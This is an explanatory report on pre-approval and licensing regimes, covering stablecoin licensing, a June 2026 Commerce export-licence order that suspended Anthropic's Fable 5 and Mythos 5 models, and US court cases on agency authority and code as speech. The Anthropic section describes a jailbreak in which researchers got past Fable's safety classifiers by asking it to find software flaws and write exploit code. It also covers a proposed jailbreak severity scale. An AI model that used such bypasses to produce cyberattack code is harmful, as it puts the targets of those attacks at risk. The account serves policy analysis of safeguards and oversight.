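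The approval requirement starts on 18 January 2027 whether or not the agencies are ready. According to *OCC Outlines Waiver Process for Stablecoin Issuers Ahead of GENIUS Act Deadline* (2026), the OCC was not yet accepting applications on 21 October 2026 because the White House budget office had not yet cleared the forms. The requirement was then 89 days away, but the OCC's two deadlines add up to 150 days, so even a company that could have filed that day might have waited until 20 March 2027 for an answer.

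The OCC's solution is to let existing issuers keep operating while it reviews their applications. It generally expects to waive the need for prior approval for those with a substantially complete application pending by 18 January. It does not plan to waive the other requirements, arguing that issuers have had 18 months to prepare. Newcomers must wait for approval. New York made a similar choice in 2015, with the same drawback that delays do little harm to existing issuers and mainly hurt companies without customers or much influence.

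### What the comparison shows

The three cases are consistent with the view that a weightier legal form lasts longer, but they don't establish it. Agencies withdrew the letters in one spring, while the BitLicense, a regulation, has lasted eleven years. However, the withdrawals came under a president who had campaigned as a friend of the crypto industry, and no governor has been hostile to the BitLicense. If it had been a federal regulation, the agency might well have announced that it would stop enforcing it, as happened with the Diffusion Rule. The GENIUS Act provides no evidence yet on how long a statute lasts, because its approval requirement has not started.

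New York could also be strict because companies wanted to operate there. A firm that left gave up customers in the country's financial capital, and probably some credibility with banks and investors. Hawaii had less to offer. Its regulator required crypto companies to hold cash or similar assets equal in value to all the cryptocurrency they kept for customers, on top of the cryptocurrency itself. Coinbase left in 2017. Hawaii then let companies operate under a trial scheme, and in 2024 it stopped requiring them to hold a state money transmitter licence. Hawaii thus dropped a requirement based on a statute, while New York kept one based on a regulation, which is a weaker legal form.

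The best explanation for the different outcomes is what companies got in return for applying. The OCC had already told banks that they could do crypto business, so the approval requirement in its 2021 letter restricted them and offered nothing new. A BitLicense gave a young company with a doubtful reputation something to show its bank. The GENIUS Act gives stablecoin issuers a clear legal status nationwide and makes unapproved rivals illegal. This would explain why one administration could end the OCC requirement and sign the GENIUS Act within five months. Neither the administration nor much of the industry objected to approval as such.

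Some of the companies that New York approved early later asked for more supervision. Circle, Ripple and Paxos all had New York approval by 2016, and in December 2025 the OCC conditionally approved national trust bank charters for all three. PYMNTS's *Three Charts Show Who Wants a Federal Bank Charter and Why* (2026) found that digital asset firms apply for federal charters because they want control of financial infrastructure. They may also like the protection from competitors. Either way, a company that has spent years and a lot of money getting a licence has little reason to campaign against the licensing requirement.

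Legal form still matters, partly because it affects whether companies will support a licence. A letter could not have assured banks that the next comptroller would answer within 120 days, because he or she could replace it. A statute can bind future regulators to a deadline and to limited grounds for refusal, which is valuable to an industry that has just spent three years under regulators it regarded as hostile. This was probably one reason crypto companies lobbied hard for the GENIUS Act.

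## Emergency powers: the licence requirement on Anthropic's models in June 2026

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic shows how quickly a government can impose an approval requirement. Senior officials heard about a possible security problem on a Thursday, and by Friday night nobody could use the company's two newest models.

### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Only selected organisations could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the alarm that followed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of financial executives. OpenAI soon gave its own select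 group a preview of a model with similar abilities.

Until then, the administration had concentrated on removing rules for AI. But on 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a possible order that would have amounted to full pre-approval. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) reported him as saying that officials were studying an order under which companies would release risky models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

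Two weeks later the idea had been dropped. The draft order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May asked developers to voluntarily give the government 90 days' access to their most capable models before launch, and a clause ruled out licensing. Trump still cancelled the ceremony at the last minute, saying that the order "could have been a blocker". *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that he had just spoken to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk, and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Sacks worried that voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory.

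Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the revision cut the government's access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had pushed for 14, and required the agencies running the scheme to consult the Commerce Secretary.

The order's official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places the 30 days before the developer releases a model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The order does not limit the time between that restricted release and a public one. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of their cyber abilities, so a developer has to ask whether its model is covered.

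The disclaimer is also narrow, providing that nothing in the section on frontier models shall "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot base a licence on that section, but the order expressly preserves any powers they have under other laws. Commerce's turn to export law ten days later went against the spirit of the order but did not break its terms.

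### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only trusted Glasswing partners could use it. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself said it had received explicit approval. Even if it had, officials had no procedure for giving an approval that bound the government.

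A couple of weeks before the letter, the administration had threatened export controls after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos access to a foreign entity that the White House said had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the case involved a global telecoms company, and that Anthropic had withdrawn the access without being threatened.

On 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else, Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, mentioned that his researchers had found a jailbreak, or a way round the safeguards, for Fable. The officials sent him to Bessent. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all companies' frontier models. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, which probably made the warning more credible. At least five other companies called officials that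 evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not describe. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

Lutnick wrote that, "until further notice", Anthropic needed an individual licence before it exported either model or gave access to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but gave no reasons, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

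Mayer Brown identifies the two provisions that Lutnick relied on:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- A section of the export regulations lets Commerce inform a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

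Commerce has fairly regularly sent "is informed" letters to stop American firms supplying chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was much broader. Lutnick cited a risk from the intelligence services of a few countries, but the requirement covered foreigners from every country, including close allies.

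The first provision also raised a procedural problem. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place. According to S&P Global (2026), he said "is informed" letters do not need one. That may be true of such letters in general, but it does not explain how Commerce could skip a step the Act requires for emerging technology.

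The regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as any company incorporated abroad. The requirement therefore covered many people living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody, including Americans, whom Lutnick had not mentioned. It later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect nationality data, presumably to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

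### How Commerce lifted the requirement

On 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 American companies and agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)).

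He left the restrictions on Fable in place, so Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This was probably because Mythos had a small number of known customers, whom officials could approve one by one. They could not do that for Fable, which was open to the public.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments from Anthropic that Lutnick recorded in return. Anthropic would look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce could bring back the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if "circumstances change". Lutnick set no criteria for that decision and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

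In its announcement *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff, and computing power for research. As in India, other expectations replaced the permission requirement, but this time they applied to a single company.

### The disputed jailbreak

Sacks gave the fullest public account of the government's case. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and officials "reluctantly" imposed the controls. In Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argues that a bypass that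 lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. Another official told Axios that rival models were not a comparable threat because none exceeded the bar Mythos had set.

Anthropic described the same discovery as routine. Its first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), said that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Later that month, Anthropic acknowledged that Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the older and much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve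 the issue.

The two sides also disagreed about what a small breach proves. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. In its view, Amazon's researchers had got into this margin but reached nothing dangerous. Officials seem to have feared that anyone who got that far could get further. Anthropic itself expected somebody to find a jailbreak eventually that opened up a wide range of cyber abilities, though nobody had yet. But if the mere possibility of a jailbreak justified a shutdown, no company could release a frontier model.

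The public evidence on whether this jailbreak was dangerous favours Anthropic, but much of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic ran the comparison tests and chose to show Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive who then called the government's response "way out of line" with the findings. Outside support was broader, though. Spencer Fane counts more than 80 cybersecurity executives who signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* puts the number above 100.

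Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the original safeguards, whose supposed failure had led to the shutdown, and the improved ones, and found both extraordinarily strong.

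Officials did not have these results on 12 June. A company with real expertise and a financial interest in Anthropic's success had warned them, and Anthropic seemed to them to be brushing the warning aside. If the warning had been right, waiting a few days for tests might have given attackers time to do serious damage. That is a good argument for acting quickly, but it became weaker as the test results came in, and Fable stayed offline for more than two weeks.

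### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce can license exports, so its requirement was lawful only if letting a foreigner use Fable counts as an export. When somebody in Canada sends Fable a question, the model typically runs on a server in the United States, and only the answer crosses the border, not the model's weights. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as access to a capability without possession of the technology.

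Commerce's earlier opinions count against the letter. The department issued one on cloud computing in 2009 and two on remote access to software, in 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown reads all three as holding that remote access is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the department's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce has to rely on its "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that chatting with a model releases neither, because the user never sees the weights, the design or the code. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

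One of several arguments on the government's side concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, the line between using a model and obtaining it is less clear. However, the export rules already deal with a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code.

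The models' answers may also count as technology. The law defines technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and detailed instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this reading arguable. It avoids the problem of release, since users plainly receive the answers, but it fits the letter badly. Lutnick restricted the models themselves, even for people who wanted help with an essay, and did not say which controlled items the answers would help anyone build.

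The government's case is strongest for the weights, which are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that these might include the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that Commerce currently lacks the power to control such access. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. The chip licences that Commerce created in November also support the inference, because they cover shipping the chips but not renting out their computing power.

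The letter's broadest claim, that any use by any foreigner is an export, looks hard to defend. Anthropic chose to negotiate, though it was already suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The company had built its litigation software on Fable and had employees in Canada. It filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in Washington on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court has ruled on the claim, so Commerce is free to use it again.

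### After the withdrawal

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners and gave officials the partners' details, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Hürriyet Daily News' *US gov't lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says*). On 8 July the administration reportedly cleared the model for a broad launch.

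OpenAI received no public order and faced no formal penalty for refusing, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. For 12 days, an official request alone kept a finished product off the general market. Kessler made the connection explicit at the July hearing. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June order.

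The details of that route are secret. The order gave agencies until 1 August to produce the voluntary framework and the classified test. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order did not define "covered frontier model", and that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, objects that officials could favour friendly companies without anyone finding out.

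Secrecy also makes the framework less effective as a safety measure. If the test is known, developers can prepare for it and outside researchers can judge whether it measures anything useful. The government has a good reason to keep some of the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass, but that doesn't justify withholding deadlines, grounds for refusal or the names of the officials who decide.

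Foreign users had no say in how access was restricted or restored. Semafor reported that European officials complained about their new dependence on decisions in Washington, because the 26 June letter restored access only for American institutions.

### What an emergency power needs

Few participants argued that the government should have no power to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set by statute. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the letter, also thinks Congress may need to give the president temporary power to restrict models.

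Such a power needs a stated standard. An official told Axios that any model at "Mythos level or above" would have to go through the administration, but no developer could look up what that level was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
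- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would score low on the scale's first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. Developers should not set the limits on their own products, but officials could use a scale like this and decide for themselves which score justifies intervention. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use an existing temporary category in the export control list to publish technical thresholds for every developer.

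The power also needs a time limit. The order applied "until further notice", which put all the pressure to settle on Anthropic, which was losing business every day and had recently filed for a stock market listing. If an order lapsed after, say, 14 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence, they would have to review a decision made in one afternoon. The limit should also apply to any conditions that replace the order. The full terms of Anthropic's commitments are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or when they end.

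Giving reasons is harder, because a public description of a jailbreak could help attackers, but the company needs to know what the problem is to fix it. On 12 June Anthropic had verbal evidence and a report that it believed, but did not know, was the basis for the order. Officials could give the company the technical evidence with the order and publish a summary after the problem is fixed.

It is hard to get a court to review an order that lasts 18 days. The company has good reason not to sue the department it is negotiating with, and if a customer sues, the government can end the case by withdrawing the order. A statute could require a judge to examine every emergency order within a week, whether or not anyone sues. Review inside the government would be quicker still. The State, Defense and Energy departments already review export licence applications, and they could check a letter like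 this one within days.

Finally, the company needs a way to comply without shutting down. Officials were worried about one kind of request, but Lutnick restricted access by nationality, which Anthropic could not check. The government eventually accepted narrower measures. Mythos was limited to a list of approved organisations, and Fable got a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. The classifier took time to train, and it interrupts more ordinary programming work than the old one did. The list needed no new technology, so on 12 June Commerce could have let Anthropic keep serving organisations it had already vetted, which would have spared Mythos's defensive users two weeks without the model. Fable's users were anonymous, and if the government was right about the jailbreak, there was probably no safe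 way to keep serving them that night, because any filter for dangerous requests might have had the same weakness.

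## Drafting for the courts: statutory authority and free speech

No court ruled on the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, but a permanent licensing scheme will probably end up in court. Officials will eventually deny a license to a company with enough at stake to pursue a lawsuit until it gets a ruling.

In the United States, such a company can dispute the agency's authority, as Theo Chino did with New York's BitLicense, or argue that the licence restricts speech the First Amendment protects. The success of the first argument depends on what Congress wrote in the statute, and that of the second mostly on how officials grant and refuse licences.

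### Drone registration

In December 2015 the FAA began requiring owners of small drones, including hobbyists, to register. Owners had to give their names and addresses, pay $5 and mark each drone with a number, and they risked up to three years in prison if they failed to register. Registration fell short of pre-approval because the FAA did not judge whether anyone's drone was safe, but courts approach the question of an agency's authority the same way for both kinds of rule.

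John Taylor, a hobbyist near Washington, challenged the rule without a lawyer. He pointed to a 2012 statute under which the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The FAA replied that a much older law already required all aircraft to be registered, and that it was only starting to enforce that law against hobbyists. It also argued that registration served the 2012 statute's general aim of improving aviation safety.

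The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected both arguments in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta* in May 2017. The FAA had never before applied the old law to hobbyists, and the new rule imposed fees, paperwork and penalties they had not previously faced. The court also held that a general aim could not override a specific ban. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," wrote Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice. He added that Congress was free to change the law.

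Congress did so that December, in a clause of the defence bill. According to the blog of Rupprecht Law, whose owner helped to bring the case, the clause restored the rules that the court had struck down, so the FAA did not have to write them again. The rule had been out of force for hobbyists for less than seven months. But Congress was restoring a $5 registration in a bill that it passes every year, and a licence that large companies opposed would be much harder to restore.

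Taylor also challenged the FAA's 2016 rule on how people may fly small drones, and this time he lost. In *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018), the D.C. Circuit relied on another section of the same 2012 statute, in which Congress told the agency to decide which drones could fly safely and to set requirements for them. That section was clear, so the judges did not need to decide what the older aviation laws allowed.

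A third rule, a September 2015 FAA notice restricting drone flights around Washington, survived because Taylor sued after four months and the law allowed only 60 days. The judges therefore never considered whether the notice was lawful. An AI licensing statute could set a similar deadline. Without one, a 2024 Supreme Court decision generally lets companies sue within six years of the date a rule first harms them, so a new firm could challenge a rule that had been in force for decades. A deadline disadvantages start-ups founded after the rule was issued, but it lets everyone else find out early whether the rule will stand.

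### Laboratory tests and the word "device"

Congress rarely forbids a rule as plainly as it did with hobby drones. More often, an agency wants to apply an old, broadly worded statute to something new. The FDA tried this with laboratory-developed tests, which are diagnostic tests that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. They include many genetic tests for cancer.

The FDA regulates medical "devices", and the riskiest ones need its approval before sale. For years it maintained that laboratory-developed tests were devices but chose not to enforce the rules against them. In May 2024 it added the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of diagnostic products, and it planned to start enforcing the requirements in phases over about four years.

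A federal district court in Texas struck down the rule on 31 March 2025. The Congressional Research Service explains that the statute defines a device by listing physical things, such as instruments, machines and implants. The judge concluded that a laboratory test is a service that professionals perform, not an article that somebody makes and sells. Another agency also administers a separate law on clinical laboratories, and Congress did not mention a role for the FDA when it strengthened that law in 1988.

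The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it deleted the ten words in a Federal Register notice (2025). Members of Congress had introduced bills to regulate these tests in three successive Congresses before the ruling. The Senate put one into an FDA funding bill in 2022, but the final law left it out. The FDA had therefore tried to impose by regulation what Congress had repeatedly failed to enact, and there was no majority in Congress ready to restore the rule.

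An AI licensing agency could run into the same problem. If its statute covers "products" or "equipment", a developer that offers its model only through a website can argue that it provides a service instead. Congress can prevent this argument by stating in the statute that giving people access to a model counts as releasing it.

### Loper Bright and major questions

The FDA would have had a better chance under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the judges thought another reading was better. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024).

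Agencies can still make decisions that Congress has clearly left to them. The Court said that if a statute validly delegates authority to an agency, "courts must respect the delegation" (quoted in Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2024).

Suppose Congress requires a licence for "dangerous software" and an agency decides that this includes chatbots. Under *Chevron*, the agency would have won if its reading was reasonable. Now a judge would decide what "dangerous software" means, and the agency could only try to persuade the judge. If Congress instead requires a licence for AI models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, it can tell the agency to set that amount by regulation. A court would then check whether the agency had stayed within any limits Congress set and had explained its choice.

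The second obstacle is the major questions doctrine. An agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly authorised it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) notes that the courts are especially suspicious when an agency claims a sweeping new power under an old statute. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court held that the power to "waive or modify" student loan rules did not let the government cancel the loans.

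The Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff decision, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, shows how far the justices disagree about the major questions doctrine. President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency statute that lets presidents "regulate" imports, and the Court ruled against him six to three. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the doctrine, stressing that no president had used the statute for tariffs in almost half a century. He wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergencies and still applies when foreign affairs are involved. But only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, so it does not bind lower courts. The other three justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of "regulate" settled the case, and the three dissenters thought the statute clearly allowed tariffs.

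An agency that tried to license frontier models under the Defense Production Act would have a weak legal case. Biden's reporting duty was fairly close to that 1950 statute's provisions on gathering information from industry. Using the statute to keep a model off the market would look much more like the tariffs, because the agency would be claiming a new power under an old statute, with huge economic stakes. The few companies that needed a licence supply much of the economy, which would weaken any argument that the rule's effects were narrow.

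The wording of the 1977 emergency statute would help the government more with AI than it did with tariffs. It lets the president act through "licenses" and prohibit exports, so the tariff decision does not rule out export licences for models. But the statute covers only transactions that involve a foreign interest in property, so it is a poor basis for controlling the release of an American model to Americans. Congress also excluded most exchanges of information from the statute, and two federal courts relied on that exclusion in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

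Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a new statute before an agency could approve or refuse AI models. They are probably right about licences for domestic release. But Congress has plainly authorised export licences, and the dispute over the June letter was about whether using a model is an export.

A new statute should state that developers need a licence before release, define "release", and name the agency that decides on applications. It can leave technical details to the agency, but Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a requirement the Supreme Court applied leniently as recently as 2025.

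### The encryption cases

Even if a statute clearly authorises a licensing rule, the rule can still be challenged on free speech grounds, because Congress must obey the First Amendment too. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when exporters needed a licence for encryption software and posting a program on the internet could count as exporting it. Three people sued over source code, the text that programmers write. Computers usually run a translation of that text, called object code, which people can barely read.

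The State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a cryptography textbook with source code printed in it, but required a licence for a disk containing the same code. In 1996 a district judge in Washington ruled for the government. He assumed that the code was speech, but found that officials were worried about what the software could do, not about any idea Karn wanted to express, so he applied the fairly lenient test that courts use when a rule restricts speech only as a side effect.

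Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish a paper about Snuffle, an encryption program he wrote as a graduate student at Berkeley, along with its source code. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one, in a decision that covered only source code. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint. The majority also objected that officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, that they had no firm deadline for a final answer, and that applicants could not go to court.

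Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. A district judge ruled against him on the grounds that source code was mainly functional, but the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in April 2000. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code does when they assess a restriction on it. It did not decide whether the licence requirement was constitutional, because the Commerce Department had just changed the rules.

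| Case | What happened after the ruling | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Karn* (district court, 1996) | An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the rules had changed, and no later ruling on speech followed | Does not bind other courts |
| *Bernstein* (Ninth Circuit panel, 1999) | The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 to rehear the case with more judges, but the government loosened the rules first, and a district judge dismissed the case in 2003 | Not a precedent |
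| *Junger* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | The case went back to the district court, and no ruling on the new rules followed | Binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee on whether the First Amendment protects source code |

*Bernstein*, the only appeals ruling to accept both that code is speech and that the government therefore cannot license it, is no longer a precedent, though people often cite it for both points. The Sixth Circuit agreed that code is speech but did not decide whether the government can license it. Since then, courts have usually upheld restrictions on software because of what it does. In a 2000 case that Mark and Scher cite, the Second Circuit upheld a requirement that sellers of trading software register with a federal regulator. In 2001, the same court ruled that computer code can be speech but still upheld a ban on distributing a program that broke the copy protection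 on DVDs.

### Are code, weights and outputs speech?

An AI licence could restrict the source code that trains and runs a model, the model's weights, or the text it produces. The case for protection as speech is strongest for source code, because engineers write it, read it and teach from it. The opposing argument is that a company's training code is an industrial tool, and that officials restrict it because of what it does. Most licensing schemes can avoid the issue by not restricting source code, since it is of limited use for building a frontier model without a great deal of computing power.

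Research papers should also be outside the licence, because courts would treat a ban on publishing them as a classic prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Stewart wrote that publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" before the government can stop it. In 1979 a district judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

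Mark and Scher think that free-speech protection for model weights is unlikely. Nobody discusses a model's billions or trillions of numbers one by one, and the numbers instruct a machine, so they are more like object code than source code. A developer could reasonably reply that researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and that the claim that weights mean nothing to people becomes weaker as researchers get better at working out what individual parts of a model do. Courts also protect the means of producing speech. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. The government probably still has the better argument, because it can say, as it did about encryption, that it restricts weights for what people can do with them.

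It is harder to say whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs. A model has no speech rights of its own under current law, but a person who uses it to write a pamphlet does. Readers have rights too, and in 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive propaganda from abroad, although the foreign governments that sent it could not claim First Amendment rights. Some scholars, however, argue that speech requires someone who intends to say something, and that neither the developer nor the user chooses a chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect outputs as the speech of the people who use the model, which seems the safer assumption for anyone drafting a statute.

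Even if a model's outputs are speech, the government may restrict them with a rule that applies whatever the speech is about, as long as the rule has a substantial connection to an important public interest. If a rule singles out particular subjects, the government must show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and courts strike down most such rules. A test of whether a model gives instructions for making a biological weapon arguably singles out a subject. Developers could also argue that training a model to pass the test may change how it answers unrelated questions.

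The government's best precedent is a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even by teaching them to resolve disputes peacefully. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. But that ban covered help to named foreign groups and left people free to speak independently. An AI licence would affect everyone who wanted to use the model, so it is more likely to survive in court if officials can refuse it only for a few extreme dangers.

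### Procedures for a licence that affects speech

In the early 1960s, Ronald Freedman showed a film in his Baltimore cinema without submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state conceded that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway for not asking. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because of the board's procedure. A cinema owner whose film the board rejected had to bring his own lawsuit, and nothing guaranteed a quick decision. The Court required three safeguards:

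- The censor must go to court to uphold a refusal, and must prove that the law does not protect the film.
- Any ban before the court rules must last only for a short, fixed period.
- The court must decide promptly.

In later cases the Court also required narrow and definite standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the speaker. But it has relaxed the procedural rules for some licences. In a 1990 case about licences for adult businesses, the leading opinion kept the requirements for deadlines and prompt court review but did not require the city to start the lawsuit. In 2002 the Court held that a permit system for events in public parks did not need the *Freedman* procedure, because officials did not consider what anyone planned to say. The system still needed clear standards that a court could apply.

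*Freedman* conflicts with the usual form of pre-approval, which makes the applicant prove that its product is safe. Mark and Scher think that approval rules can satisfy the courts with the right procedures, but the procedures they list include putting the burden of proof on the government. As a compromise, a law could require the developer to run the tests and hand over the results, then require the government to prove in court that the results justify a refusal. This would give up some of the advantage of pre-approval, because the government would lose when the evidence was unclear.

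A weak licensing clause might read:

> No person may release an advanced AI model without the Administrator's approval. The Administrator may refuse approval if release would be contrary to national security or the public interest.

A developer could not tell from this whether its model was "advanced", what it had to prove or when it would get an answer. An Administrator could also refuse a model for criticising the president and call that the public interest. A repaired version, with illustrative numbers, might read:

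> 1. A developer must obtain a licence before it supplies a covered model's weights to the public or gives the public access to the model over the internet. A covered model is a general-purpose AI model whose training used more computation than the Administrator specifies by regulation.
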